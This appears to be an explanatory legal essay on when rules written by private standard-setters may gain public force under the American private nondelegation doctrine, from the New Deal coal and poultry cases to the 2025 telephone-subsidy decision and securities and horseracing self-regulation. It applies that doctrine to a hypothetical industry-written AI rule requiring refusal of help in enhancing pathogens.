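# When private rules may carry public force: delegation to private standard-setters and AI safety rules

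## How a private rule comes to have legal force

A government delegates to a private standard-setter when it gives legal effect to rules written by a body outside government, such as a company, trade association, standards organisation or auditor. Electrical codes and many product-safety specifications gain legal force this way. This legal effect, or public force, may be a duty, a penalty, a licence condition, a presumption in court or protection from liability. American constitutional law and European Union law both restrict such delegation because it lets people who hold no public office shape what everyone else must do.

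The practice now matters for AI models with extensive knowledge of biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists safeguards against the use of such models to make biological weapons. The Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says that it does not intend the list to be "prescriptive", so a developer that ignores it breaks no rule. Suppose, though, that an industry body wrote a rule requiring models to refuse any request for help in making a pathogen more contagious or more lethal, unless the user is a verified researcher, and that a government wanted this pathogen rule to bind every developer, including those that never joined the body. The pathogen rule is an example of a safety line, meaning a rule that fixes what an AI model must refuse, or what safeguards it needs once it reaches a stated capability.

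Private organisations have already tried to define where such a line should run. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, presents a test of 542 requests, which 15 subject specialists wrote by hand and sorted into three groups: 249 that models should refuse for everyone, 149 that they should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 that they should always answer. SecureBio ran the test on 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates for the dangerous requests ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%. Even the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download) refused fewer than half of them.

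That spread is a good argument for a single binding rule, but it doesn't show who should write the rule. Someone who wants dangerous help can go to the most permissive model, and SecureBio puts the closed models only about four months ahead of the open ones in capability.

### Why governments use private standard-setters

The National Electrical Code is an everyday example of a private rule that gains legal force. The National Fire Protection Association, a private non-profit, writes the code and revises it every three years. States and cities adopt it, often with amendments, and from then on an electrician who ignores it breaks the law. Legislators can thus adopt rules on wire gauges and earthing that few of them could have written.

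American federal policy generally favors using private standards. According to OMB's *Circular A-119*, an instruction from the White House budget office to federal agencies, private standards spare the government the cost of developing its own, make goods cheaper to buy and regulation cheaper to comply with, and bring in private expertise. Congress wrote the policy into statute in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, as OMB notes in the revised circular. In March 2026, the White House took the same approach to AI, recommending that Congress rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal body to write AI rules, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026).

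Expertise is probably the strongest of these reasons where biological misuse is concerned. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), which drew on experts across the member firms, warns that AI agents combined with specialised biological software may have capabilities that do not show when either is evaluated alone. An agency without access to the models would struggle to discover this. Developers themselves have also not settled the details of a workable rule. According to the Forum's 2025 taxonomy, all of its members' published frameworks mention training models to refuse and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, but only some mention filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The taxonomy lists identity verification, on which the pathogen rule's exception for researchers would depend, among the experimental or proposed techniques.

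Private bodies can also act faster than government. Federal rulemaking commonly takes a year or more, while a private body can revise its text at its next meeting. AI safeguards change faster than federal rules can. During the three months in which SecureBio finished its study, refusals of dangerous requests by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30%, while those by GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell. But when a government gives a private text legal force, the version officials examined may not be the version in use a few months later. Relying on private expertise also has a drawback, because the people who know most about the models mostly work for the companies that sell them.

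### The ladder of legal forms

A government that likes the pathogen rule can support it in several ways. These range roughly from giving the rule no public force to letting a private body make law for others.

1. Voluntary adoption. A developer follows the rule by choice, and the state attaches no legal consequence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports an arrangement of this type, in which six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.
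2. A contract or procurement condition. The rule binds whoever signs, as when a government department buys AI services only from developers that promise in the contract to apply the pathogen rule.
3. A legal duty to keep one's own published rule. Each developer writes a frontier safety framework, a document stating its capability thresholds and the safeguards each requires, and a regulator fines a developer that releases a model without the safeguards it promised.
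4. A safe harbour or presumption. Following the rule brings a legal advantage, though ignoring it is no offence: a court might presume, for instance, that a developer that applied the pathogen rule took reasonable care.
5. Incorporation by reference. A public body makes the private document law by citing it, as in a regulation that orders every developer to comply with the 2026 edition of the pathogen rule.
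6. A private proposal that an agency approves. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a coal statute under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or modify them.
7. A private rule that binds others with no public decision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the largest coal producers and their workers settle wages and hours for smaller producers as well.

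A private rule reaches more developers as its legal force increases. Voluntary adoption, a contract and a duty to keep one's own rule all apply to a developer that has accepted the rule in some sense, although a company that depends on government customers may have little real choice about the contract. A safe harbour also affects developers that never agreed to the rule. Such a developer may find that following the pathogen rule is its cheapest defence in court, even though the law lets it prove its care in some other way. Incorporation by reference removes that option.

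It also matters whether a public official decides anything. A static incorporation adopts one fixed edition of a standard, so officials can read the text before they give it legal force. Under a dynamic incorporation, future editions bind automatically, so the private body can change the law by voting to revise its standard. This comes close to letting the private body make law directly, whatever the regulation calls it. AI safety rules are especially exposed to this problem because the argument that private bodies can update rules faster than governments also favors letting new editions take effect at once.

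A private rule can later acquire legal force. OMB's circular (1998) described private consensus standards as often appropriate for both procurement and regulation, so the same text can be a contract term in one setting and a legal duty in another. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Washington was considering whether to give the AI accord legal force.

Writing a rule is also a different power from enforcing it. A private body may inspect, certify, investigate or fine under a rule in any of the seven forms. The AI accord, for example, combines a voluntary rule with independent audits. In American horseracing, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority has a role in both writing and enforcing rules. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the Federal Trade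 Commission. It can also open investigations, impose fines and sue in federal court. The Congressional Research Service reports that federal appeals courts disagree about whether those enforcement powers are constitutional. A developer could therefore be subject to a lawful rule that a private body enforces unlawfully.

### How much discretion, and to whom

American courts have two doctrines for arrangements like these. Under the public nondelegation doctrine, Congress may give an agency discretion only with an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The doctrine rests on the vesting clause of Article I of the Constitution, which places all federal legislative power in Congress. The intelligible-principle test dates from a 1928 case, *J. W. Hampton*. A court checks whether the statute sets out the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority.

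In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the test to a charge on telephone companies. A 1996 statute requires carriers to pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The statute sets no maximum, and for the first quarter of 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the charge at 25.2% of each carrier's projected revenue. Consumers' Research challenged the scheme, arguing that Congress had to supply a cap or a rate. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, disagreed. The statute requires the agency to raise a "sufficient" amount, which she read as both a floor and a ceiling, and it limits the subsidies to services that are widely used, affordable and essential. She reasoned that a number would not have guaranteed more control, since a statute with a cap could still leave the agency free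 to charge any amount below it. The three dissenters thought the criteria were much looser, a set of factors that the agency could trade off against one another.

The test is easy to pass. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes under it, both in 1935. The Court has shown little interest in changing the test since. In June 2026 it declined to hear a challenge to an environmental statute. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* describes that challenge as a chance to modify or replace the test. A statute would very likely pass if it directed an agency to set refusal rules for AI models, named catastrophic biological misuse as the harm to prevent, and specified which models it covered.

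As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from giving a private actor unsupervised governmental authority. A private body may take part in federal regulation only as a subordinate of a public agency, which must keep authority over it, monitor its work, and make the decision itself. The Service's *Privatization and the Constitution* notes that courts generally uphold delegations to agencies but scrutinize delegations to private parties more closely.

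It is not fully settled why private recipients of delegated power should be treated differently from public ones. Lawyers point to three parts of the Constitution, including Articles I and II. If the power is legislative, Article I gives it to Congress. If it is executive, the vesting clause of Article II may matter, because it gives the executive power to the President. Under Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence in the Supreme Court's 2025 decision, an official who fills in the details of a statute exercises executive power if the statute contains an intelligible principle, and legislative power if it does not. On that view, a private body that fills in such details exercises executive power outside the President's control. *An Executive-Power Non-Delegation Doctrine for the Private Administration of Federal Law* develops a possible limit from Article II but treats it as something courts and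 scholars have yet to work out.

The third source is the Fifth Amendment's guarantee that the federal government will not take life, liberty or property "without due process of law". The concern here is bias, because members of an industry body compete with the firms that their rule would bind, and a safety rule can burden some firms more than others. The Frontier Model Forum observes that refusal training may be less robust in open-weight models, so a rule built around refusals could burden the makers of open models more than the makers of closed ones. Such a rule might still be good, but the due process objection is that a rival should not impose it.

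Some scholars doubt that there is a single private nondelegation doctrine. Volokh, in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, calls it "elusive, if not nonexistent" and separates several objections that courts conflate: whether Congress can give a particular power away, whether a particular recipient can hold it, and how the power will work in practice. This is a useful caution against speaking loosely of a ban on private delegation, but a drafter can't rely on it much, because the Supreme Court in 2025 treated the private delegation claim as separate, with its own precedents and test.

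The Court also kept the two doctrines apart. The appeals court had struck down the telephone charge because Congress gave the FCC broad discretion and the FCC then relied on a private company for financial projections. It held that the two steps together were unlawful even if each was lawful alone. Justice Kagan rejected this, writing that the doctrines "do not operate on the same axis", so weak guidance from Congress and reliance on a private adviser do not make each other worse.

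For the pathogen rule, a statute can therefore pass either test and fail the other. Suppose Congress defines the biological harm precisely and orders an agency to enforce whatever refusal rule the industry body adopts, with no power to reject it. Congress has given enough guidance, but a private party has made the decision. Now suppose Congress tells an agency to regulate AI as it sees fit, and the agency writes every word itself. No private party governs anyone, but the objection is that Congress has supplied no policy or boundary. Defining the goal more precisely would fix the second statute but not the first.

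European Union law has its own limit on delegation, which the Court of Justice derived in *Meroni* (1958) from the balance of powers among the institutions the treaties established. A developer that sells its models in both the United States and the European Union may meet the same safety rule in two legal forms, one lawful and the other not. The question is which forms of legal force a rule on catastrophic misuse can take under each system, and on what conditions.

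## The case against letting private parties make law for their competitors

American law is strictest about private rules that bind others without any public decision. The Supreme Court explained why in two cases from the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of laws for recovery from the Depression. In both, Congress had tried to rescue a troubled industry by letting its members write rules for the whole trade.

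### The poultry code

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" and submit them to the President for approval. An approved code bound every firm in the trade, including those outside the association. Breaking it was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $500 per offence, and each day counted as a separate offence. The associations behind the code for live poultry in and around New York City represented about 90% of the trade. Their code set a forty-hour week and a minimum wage of fifty cents an hour, and it stopped slaughterhouses from letting customers pick out individual birds.

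Prosecutors won convictions against the operators of two Brooklyn slaughterhouses on eighteen counts of breaking the code, ten of them for letting buyers choose their chickens. The Supreme Court reversed the convictions in *Schechter Corp. v. United States* (1935). The government had defended the codes as a cooperative effort by industry, but Chief Justice Hughes wrote that they were laws because they bound firms that had never agreed to them.

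The government also relied on expertise, which is the reason that matters most for AI and biology. It argued that the people who knew each industry's problems best would write the rules, and that Congress had used private rules before. Congress had recognised miners' customs about claims and had drawn on outside help to fix the standard height of drawbars, the bars that couple railway wagons. Hughes did not question those examples, but he thought it a different matter to let trade associations "enact the laws they deem to be wise and beneficent" for a whole industry. He called such a delegation "unknown to our law".

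The President had approved the poultry code, however, so the Court also had to decide whether his approval cured the problem. The Court held that it did not, because Congress had given him almost no standard for judging a code. The statute never defined "fair competition". It required him to find that the associations were representative and that the code would not promote monopoly, but those requirements barely limited what a code could contain. *Schechter* is therefore mainly a case about the public nondelegation doctrine. Its remarks about trade associations became more important a year later, when the Court considered a scheme in which no official approved the rules.

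### The coal code

The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 divided the soft-coal industry into 23 districts and set up a code covering prices, trade practices and labour. District boards were to fix minimum prices. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's annual tonnage agreed maximum hours with representatives of more than half its mine workers, every member of the code had to accept those hours. Minimum wages were set the same way within each district or group of districts. Producers and miners had to file their wage agreements with a federal labour board, but the statute did not require the board's approval. Because the producers' threshold was based on tonnage rather than the number of firms, a fairly small number of large companies could meet it.

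Joining the code was formally voluntary, but the statute taxed all soft coal at 15% of its price at the mine and gave 90% of the tax back to producers that joined and complied. On coal worth $2 a ton, an outsider paid 30 cents and a member paid 3 cents. The federal government also refused to buy coal from producers that did not comply, and it made its contractors promise to buy only from members for government work.

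James Walter Carter, the president of the Carter Coal Company and a shareholder in it, sued the company to stop it from joining. Its directors believed that the statute was unconstitutional and bad economics, but they decided to join because they feared that the tax might bankrupt the firm.

The Supreme Court ruled for Carter in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Justice Sutherland, writing for the majority, held that the tax was really a penalty, and that accepting the code under such a threat was "not to exercise a choice, but to surrender to force". The larger producers and the miners' majority therefore had the power to "regulate the affairs of an unwilling minority". He called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the power went to private persons whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of others in the same business. The evidence showed that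 coal firms disagreed about the code because some competed only with other coal firms, while others also competed with natural gas and electricity.

Sutherland also struck down the labour rules on the separate ground that mining was a local activity outside Congress's power over interstate commerce. The Court soon abandoned that narrow view of commerce, but it still relies on the delegation ruling. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the majority in that 2025 case cited it for the rule that agencies may not hand governmental power to private entities.

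No justice defended the coal industry's power over hours and wages in 1936. Chief Justice Hughes wrote separately but agreed that the power was invalid. Justice Cardozo, who would have upheld the price rules, expressed no opinion on the labour rules because he thought it too early to judge them. The majority did not decide whether the price rules were constitutional on their own. It struck them down only because it thought Congress would not have passed them without the labour rules.

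### The argument in premises

Sutherland thought the point so clear that he spent less than two pages on it. His reasoning, with one gap filled, runs as follows.

1. Making rules that bind people without their consent is a governmental function.
2. Anyone who exercises a governmental function must be disinterested, or at least accountable to the public.
3. A firm's competitors are neither.
4. Therefore a statute that lets competitors make rules for a firm denies it due process of law.

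Sutherland roughly stated the claims about government and about competitors. He only hinted at the claim that connects them, when he contrasted private persons with an official body, which he called "presumptively disinterested". The words about accountability are not his, but the argument does not work without them.

The claim about governmental functions depends on the words "without their consent". Private parties often make binding rules for one another. A lease binds a tenant and a union contract binds an employer, and nobody thinks that the landlord or the union is governing. *Carter Coal* is different because the producers who stayed out had not consented, and the penalty for refusing made the consent of those who joined barely voluntary.

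It is hard to say how large a penalty must be before a firm's consent no longer counts. A tenfold difference in tax was clearly too much. Hughes, however, distinguished the poultry code from a law that would "merely" give voluntary associations "privileges or immunities", which leaves some room for a safe harbour. But a firm can fear losing legal protection as much as it fears a tax, and neither opinion provides a test for distinguishing a penalty from the loss of a privilege.

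### Imposing a rule, waiving one and triggering one

It is also not obvious when a private group has made a rule. The Court considered this problem in three land disputes between neighbours, two of which Sutherland cited.

In *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912), a city ordinance let the owners of two-thirds of the property along a street ask for a building line, a boundary in front of which nobody could build. A city committee then had to draw the line and could choose only its distance from the street, between five and thirty feet. Eubank already had a permit for a house when his neighbours petitioned. The committee set the line about fourteen feet back, where most of the existing houses stood, and his planned bay window crossed it by about three feet. The Court struck down the ordinance because it let one set of owners control the property of another "solely for their own interest or even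 capriciously", with no standard to guide them.

Five years later, in *Cusack v. City of Chicago* (1917), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a similar-looking ordinance. Chicago banned billboards on mostly residential blocks unless the owners of most of the frontage consented. The Court explained that Richmond's neighbours could impose a restriction, whereas Chicago's could only remove one that the city had written. It added that the advertising company had little reason to object to a consent clause that might help it, since without the clause the ban would have been absolute. Justice McKenna, who had written the Richmond opinion, dissented.

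But a drafter can manufacture this distinction. Richmond could have banned all building within thirty feet of the street and let two-thirds of the owners lift the ban, and the neighbours would have had much the same power.

In *Seattle Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the Court struck down a rule that required neighbours' consent for a home for the elderly poor. A charity wanted to replace its home for about fourteen people with a fireproof building for thirty, which Seattle's zoning rules allowed only if the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet agreed. Formally, the neighbours had the power to lift a restriction, as in Chicago. But Chicago had evidence that billboards attracted fires, rubbish and crime, which justified its ban whether or not neighbours objected, while Seattle had no evidence that the home would harm anyone. By allowing the home at all, the city had in effect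 found it consistent with the public interest, and had then let the neighbours overrule that finding for "selfish reasons or arbitrarily".

The wording of a rule matters less than whether a public body has judged the activity harmful. A public body that restricts an activity as harmful may let the people most affected relax the restriction, but it may not let private parties forbid something it has declared acceptable. A city may also set building lines itself. In *Gorieb v. Fox* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a setback rule that the city council had written and to which the council kept the power to grant exceptions.

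A private group can also hold the power to bring a public rule into effect. In *Carter Coal*, the government argued that the producers had only this power. Congress often passes laws that take effect when some event happens, it said, and here the event was an agreement between producers and miners. Hughes rejected the analogy in his separate opinion because, if a private agreement could count as such an event, Congress could let anyone make law by calling their orders "events".

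Three years later, in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld the Tobacco Inspection Act. The Act authorised the Secretary of Agriculture to set standards for tobacco and to designate auction markets where no one could sell tobacco without an official inspection. The Secretary could designate a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted were in favour. Warehouse owners and auctioneers, whose businesses the rule would bind, objected that the growers were making law. The Court disagreed, holding that the vote was merely a condition on applying a regulation that Congress had made.

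The tobacco case differs fairly clearly from the coal case, because tobacco growers voted yes or no on a public scheme, while coal producers set hours and wages. The difference from Richmond is smaller, since the owners there also brought a public ordinance into effect. But their request forced the committee to act, while the growers' vote only allowed the Secretary to act, and he could suspend inspection where he had too few inspectors or a market handled too little tobacco. Letting a private group block government action is legally much safer than letting it compel that action.

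### Disinterest and accountability

The claim is that rule-makers must be disinterested or accountable. Requiring disinterest alone would also disqualify legislators, who own businesses, take donations and protect the industries in their districts. But legislators are accountable to voters, who can remove them, and agencies are accountable to courts, which can review what they do.

The justices themselves put a good deal of weight on accountability. In *Roberge*, Justice Butler noted that the neighbours owed no official duty, followed no legislative standard and faced no review if they refused consent. Hughes made a related point in *Schechter*, comparing the poultry code with the work of the Federal Trade Commission, which acted on formal complaints, held hearings, supported its findings with evidence and answered to the courts. The makers of the codes had no comparable procedure.

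This is a problem for anyone who wants a flat ban on private rule-making, because a legislature could give a private body most of these features. It could specify what the body's rules must achieve, require hearings, exclude members with a financial stake and let a court review the result. The case against rule-making by competitors would then apply weakly or not at all.

Competitors are a more straightforward case, though Sutherland claimed only that their interests are often adverse. Two safeguards on the coal rules give some reason to think he overstated the danger, but neither would have protected a small producer much. The producers who wrote the rules would have had to follow them, and they needed the agreement of most of the miners. A rule that applies equally to everyone can still cost some far more than others, as Eubank found when the building line followed the fronts of houses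 his neighbours had already built. A wage that a large mechanised mine pays easily might close a smaller mine where men dig by hand. The miners would have voted in their own interest, and could well have preferred the higher wage.

Sutherland looked at who held the power and what they stood to gain, not at whether any producer had acted in bad faith. No one had yet agreed on any hours or wages under the statute, so there was no conduct to examine. His approach seems right, because a rule can benefit both the public and the firms that wrote it, which often makes motives mixed and hard to prove.

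### The source of the doctrine

The old cases support more than one of the constitutional sources that lawyers have proposed for the doctrine.

*Carter Coal* is best read as a due process decision. Sutherland wrote that the scheme denied rights that the Fifth Amendment protects, and he relied on the building-line and old-people's-home cases. Those cases concerned cities, which the federal separation of powers between Congress, President and courts does not govern, and they rest on the Fourteenth Amendment, which imposes due process on the states. *a modest revision of accepted wisdom* (2017), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, accordingly reads the coal decision as a ruling about due process rather than the separation of powers, and stresses the decision's hostility to "class legislation".

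But Sutherland also spoke of "legislative delegation" and cited the passage in *Schechter* about trade associations. In that passage, Hughes reasoned from Article I that Congress is not permitted to "abdicate or to transfer to others" its essential functions. On this reading, the coal producers' bias made the scheme worse, but even a fair private body could not have held the power. Hughes's separate opinion in the coal case treated the two objections separately, finding first a delegation without standards and then a breach of due process that would exist even if the delegation were permissible.

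Volokh thinks there is no separate doctrine for private delegation. He treats the complaint about self-interested coal producers as a concern about how a power will work in practice, which would apply equally to a self-interested public board. Volokh (2023) concludes that courts should look for "specific objectionable factors" instead of asking whether the recipient is public or private. He grants that these factors might be more common in the private sector, but he treats that as an empirical question. He does not deny that Congress faces limits on delegation. In *Shadow Debate over Private Nondelegation* (2015), he imagines Congress telling the President to make all the laws and going home, and he points out that anyone who finds that unconstitutional accepts some nondelegation principle.

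In 2025, Justice Jackson took up Volokh's argument in a short concurrence in the telephone-charge case. She doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine is "a viable and independent doctrine in the first place". Citing Volokh's article, she found nothing in the Constitution's text to support "a per se rule barring private delegations", and little support in history or precedent. Volokh quotes the concurrence in *My private nondelegation article and Reason Foundation amicus brief cited*.

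Defenders of the doctrine have some fairly good replies. Jackson joined a majority opinion in the same case that treated the rule against private delegation as established law, even though it found no violation. Defenders can also argue that the Constitution needs no express ban, because Article I gives legislative power to Congress, and a trade association is not Congress. But a federal agency is not Congress either, and courts let agencies write rules under the intelligible-principle test. Defenders then have to explain why an agency may fill in the details of a statute and a private body may not. They usually cite Article II, which puts agencies under the President, who answers to voters.

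Volokh's argument is strongest in the due process cases, where the courts objected mainly to bias and the lack of standards. It is less convincing if the objection is that nobody in government made the decision, because a court can't fix that by examining how fair the private decision-makers were.

The choice of constitutional source therefore changes the result in some cases. Suppose Congress gave a panel of retired biologists with no money in the industry the power to make binding rules on AI refusals, told them what harm to prevent and let courts review their rules. A judge who looked for bias might well approve, but a judge who relied on the vesting clauses would find that no public official had decided that developers must obey. If Congress instead created a federal board and filled its seats with executives from the largest AI companies, the decision would be public, so the vesting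 objection would mostly disappear, but the bias would remain. A federal appeals court used due process in much this way against Amtrak, the passenger railway, in 2016.

The constitutional source of the limit matters for state laws too. The vesting clauses of the federal Constitution don't limit state legislatures, but the Fourteenth Amendment does. If a state let leading AI companies make rules for other developers, those developers could rely on *Eubank* and *Roberge* in a federal constitutional challenge. Any argument about who may legislate would have to rest on the state's own constitution.

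### A safety line written by the leading labs

If Congress copied the coal statute for AI, companies that account for two-thirds of the computing power used to train the most capable models could agree on the pathogen rule, which would then bind every developer. Every developer would pay a tax of 15% on its revenue, but those that signed on to the rule would get most of it back.

This statute would almost certainly fail. The leading labs would be regulating their rivals, and the costs would fall unevenly. A company with hundreds of millions of users can spread the cost of verifying researchers' identities across them, but a start-up cannot. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't check who uses it afterwards, so the exception for verified researchers would be of little use to it. The objection in *Carter Coal* applies even if the labs sincerely want to prevent a biological attack.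 The scale of the danger would not save the statute either. The government made that argument about the Depression, and Hughes replied that "extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power".

The tobacco case offers one way to redraft the pathogen rule. Congress, or an agency following its instructions, would write the rule, and the agency could put it into effect only if developers voted for it. That is probably lawful, but it gives up most of the benefit of private drafting, because officials would have to write the technical details themselves. Companies that disliked the rule could also vote against it.

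Congress might instead ban the release of any model above a certain biological capability and let a majority of developers lift the ban for a particular model. This would resemble the billboard ordinance if Congress had good evidence that such models are dangerous. But the Chicago neighbours had to live beside the billboard, whereas a rival lab gains customers if a competing model is never released. If Congress had treated the models as acceptable in principle, the labs' veto would look much more like the one that blocked the old people's home.

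The more promising change is to let the labs propose the rule and have an agency decide. The Supreme Court upheld a revised coal statute that worked this way in *Sunshine Anthracite* (1940). But an official's approval is not enough by itself. The President had approved the poultry code, and the Court still struck it down because Congress had not told him what made a code fair.

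## How much control a public agency must keep over a private rule-writer

In 1937, a year after *Carter Coal*, Congress passed a new coal statute. Producers again had a large part in regulating their own industry, but this time a federal commission made the decisions. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because, Justice Douglas wrote, the producers worked "subordinately" to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over them and set the prices itself. Subordination is still the test for private rule-writing in federal law. Later courts have had to decide which powers the agency needs and whether it matters if the agency rarely uses them.

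### The second coal statute

The 1937 statute put about twenty district boards of coal producers under the National Bituminous Coal Commission. Each board proposed minimum prices for its district, on its own initiative or on the Commission's order. The statute required the board to start from average production costs and propose prices that were fair between producers and took account of consumers. The Commission then approved, rejected or changed the proposal, and coordinated prices between districts that sold in the same markets. Selling below the minimum price became illegal only after the Commission had taken these steps.

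Under the 1935 rule on working hours, no official could block or change what the larger producers and the miners had agreed on.

The Supreme Court had found the old scheme compulsory in 1936, and the new one taxed producers who stayed out even more heavily. On coal worth $2 a ton, a producer outside the code now paid 39 cents more in tax than a member did, up from 27 cents under the earlier statute. Douglas accepted that the tax was mainly a sanction but upheld it because Congress may use a tax to enforce rules that it has the power to make. A private body may therefore help write rules for firms that do not want to take part, as long as a public agency decides what the rules are.

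Douglas also pointed out that the industry would have broken the antitrust laws if it had agreed on prices by itself. The Commission's decision made the price-fixing lawful and binding on producers.

The two coal cases also differ in that the 1937 boards dealt with prices rather than hours and wages, and Congress gave them detailed standards. Douglas rejected the objection to the private boards in a few sentences. He did not say which of the Commission's powers mattered most, or whether the result would change if the Commission approved everything the boards sent it. The Court took up the second question 85 years after his opinion.

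### What the telephone administrator did

The private body in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court case about the charge on telephone carriers, was the Universal Service Administrative Company, a non-profit owned by an association of carriers. The FCC made it the permanent administrator of the subsidy fund in 1998.

The charge is a percentage of each carrier's projected revenue, calculated by dividing the fund's projected expenses for the next quarter by the carriers' total projected revenue. If the expenses come to 25% of the revenue, a carrier that expects to earn $100 million pays $25 million. The company produces both figures. It gets the revenue figure by adding up estimates that the carriers send in. Projecting expenses takes more work because the company has to estimate what the subsidy programmes will cost, but the FCC's rules settle who qualifies and how to calculate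 each subsidy. If a rule is unclear, the company must ask the FCC what it means.

The company submits its expense figures at least sixty days before the quarter begins and its revenue figures at least thirty days before. The FCC reviews the figures and may revise them, then calculates the charge and publishes it. The FCC then has fourteen days to change the charge. If it does nothing in that time, the charge is "deemed approved" under its regulations.

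The challengers, led by the non-profit Consumers' Research, argued that those two words let private figures become law without any action by the agency. Justice Kagan disagreed, because by then the FCC has already reviewed the figures and published a charge based on them. The fourteen days only give it time to change its mind. She also relied on the FCC's wider control over the company. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and will reconsider any of its decisions from scratch if someone complains. The Supreme Court therefore upheld the arrangement, but its reasoning would not protect a scheme in which a private text became binding without the agency reading it.

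### The rubber-stamp objection

Consumers' Research also argued that the FCC's formal approval of the company's figures was a rubber stamp, because the agency almost never changed them.

The Supreme Court held that the number of changes was legally irrelevant. Kagan wrote that it is enough if a private recommendation cannot take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". She noted that in 1940 the Court had not asked how often the Commission rejected the coal boards' prices.

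She added that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret. The FCC might not be paying attention, as the challengers believed. But former FCC commissioners had told the Court that the company showed the agency its projections informally before filing them, so much of the discussion took place out of public view. The FCC's rules also left the company so few decisions that there may have been little to argue about.

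A formal test has practical advantages that Kagan did not mention. If courts counted rejections, an agency could protect its rules by turning down a few proposals for show. A rule's validity would also depend on how hard particular officials had thought about it, which is difficult to prove and might change when new officials took over.

Kagan's innocent explanations depend on facts about the telephone scheme, but her rule also applies to schemes without similar facts. An agency that approves everything because it is overwhelmed passes her test as easily as one that approves everything because it settled every disagreement in advance.

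No justice wrote in support of the rubber-stamp argument. Justice Gorsuch, whom Justices Thomas and Alito joined in dissent, thought Congress had unlawfully given the FCC the power to tax. That settled the case for him, so he did not rule on the private company's role.

Gorsuch's account of the facts was critical of the company, though. FCC rules ensure that most of its directors represent carriers or groups that benefit from the subsidies, such as schools and libraries. The charge rose from less than 4% of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025, partly because that revenue had shrunk. He suggested that the carriers put up with the increase because they could pass it on to their customers. A private body's interests can thus differ from the public's even when its members pay the charge themselves.

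Gorsuch also listed issues that the parties had not raised, including whether the directors' financial interests violated due process and whether the company's leaders were federal officers whom the government had to appoint under the Constitution's Appointments Clause. Gulf Coast Racing, one of the challengers to the federal horseracing statute, has since asked the Court whether that clause applied to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, according to the docket tracker Supreme Court Report. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that it did.

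It is also unclear whether subordination is always enough. Kagan emphasised that the telephone company made no policy and that, for the revenue figures, it was "just doing arithmetic". A body that drafts safety rules, by contrast, makes policy choices all the time. In the horseracing case *Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), Chief Judge Sutton of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated subordination as the constitutional minimum. He did not decide whether a subordinate private body could still have too much power, because both sides had accepted subordination as the test.

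### The securities model

Private bodies have written rules with real policy content for the American securities industry for decades. The Maloney Act, which Congress passed in 1938, relies on self-regulatory organisations, private bodies that propose and enforce rules for their own industry under a public agency's oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees one such organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

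A self-regulatory organisation sends a proposed rule to the SEC, which approves it if it is consistent with the statute. An unwise rule can pass that test. But the SEC may also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the organisation's rules whenever it considers this necessary or appropriate, so it can repeal a rule it dislikes or insert one the industry never proposed.

Federal appeals courts upheld this arrangement in a series of cases between 1952 and 1982, which the Sixth Circuit cited as a good illustration of lawful private participation. In the Fifth Circuit's decision in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Duncan read the same cases more narrowly. He thought they rested largely on the SEC's power over the content of the rules, and noted that none of the courts had considered whether private bodies may hold executive power, such as the power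 to investigate and punish. This seriously limits what the cases prove about enforcement, but has much less effect on what they prove about rule-writing.

### Horseshoes and the power to disagree

Congress modeled the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 on the securities industry but left out an important part of that model. The Act replaced 38 separate state systems with national rules on doping and track safety in thoroughbred racing. A private body, the Authority, writes the rules. Five of its nine board members come from outside the industry and four from inside. Industry fees fund its work. Its rules override state law, and anyone who rides, trains or owns a horse in the races it covers must register and agree to obey them.

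When the Authority proposes a rule, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publishes it for comment and must decide on it within sixty days. The 2020 text required the FTC to approve any proposal that was consistent with the statute and with rules it had already approved. The FTC could recommend changes but could make them itself only through interim rules, when it had good cause and needed to protect horses or the integrity of the sport.

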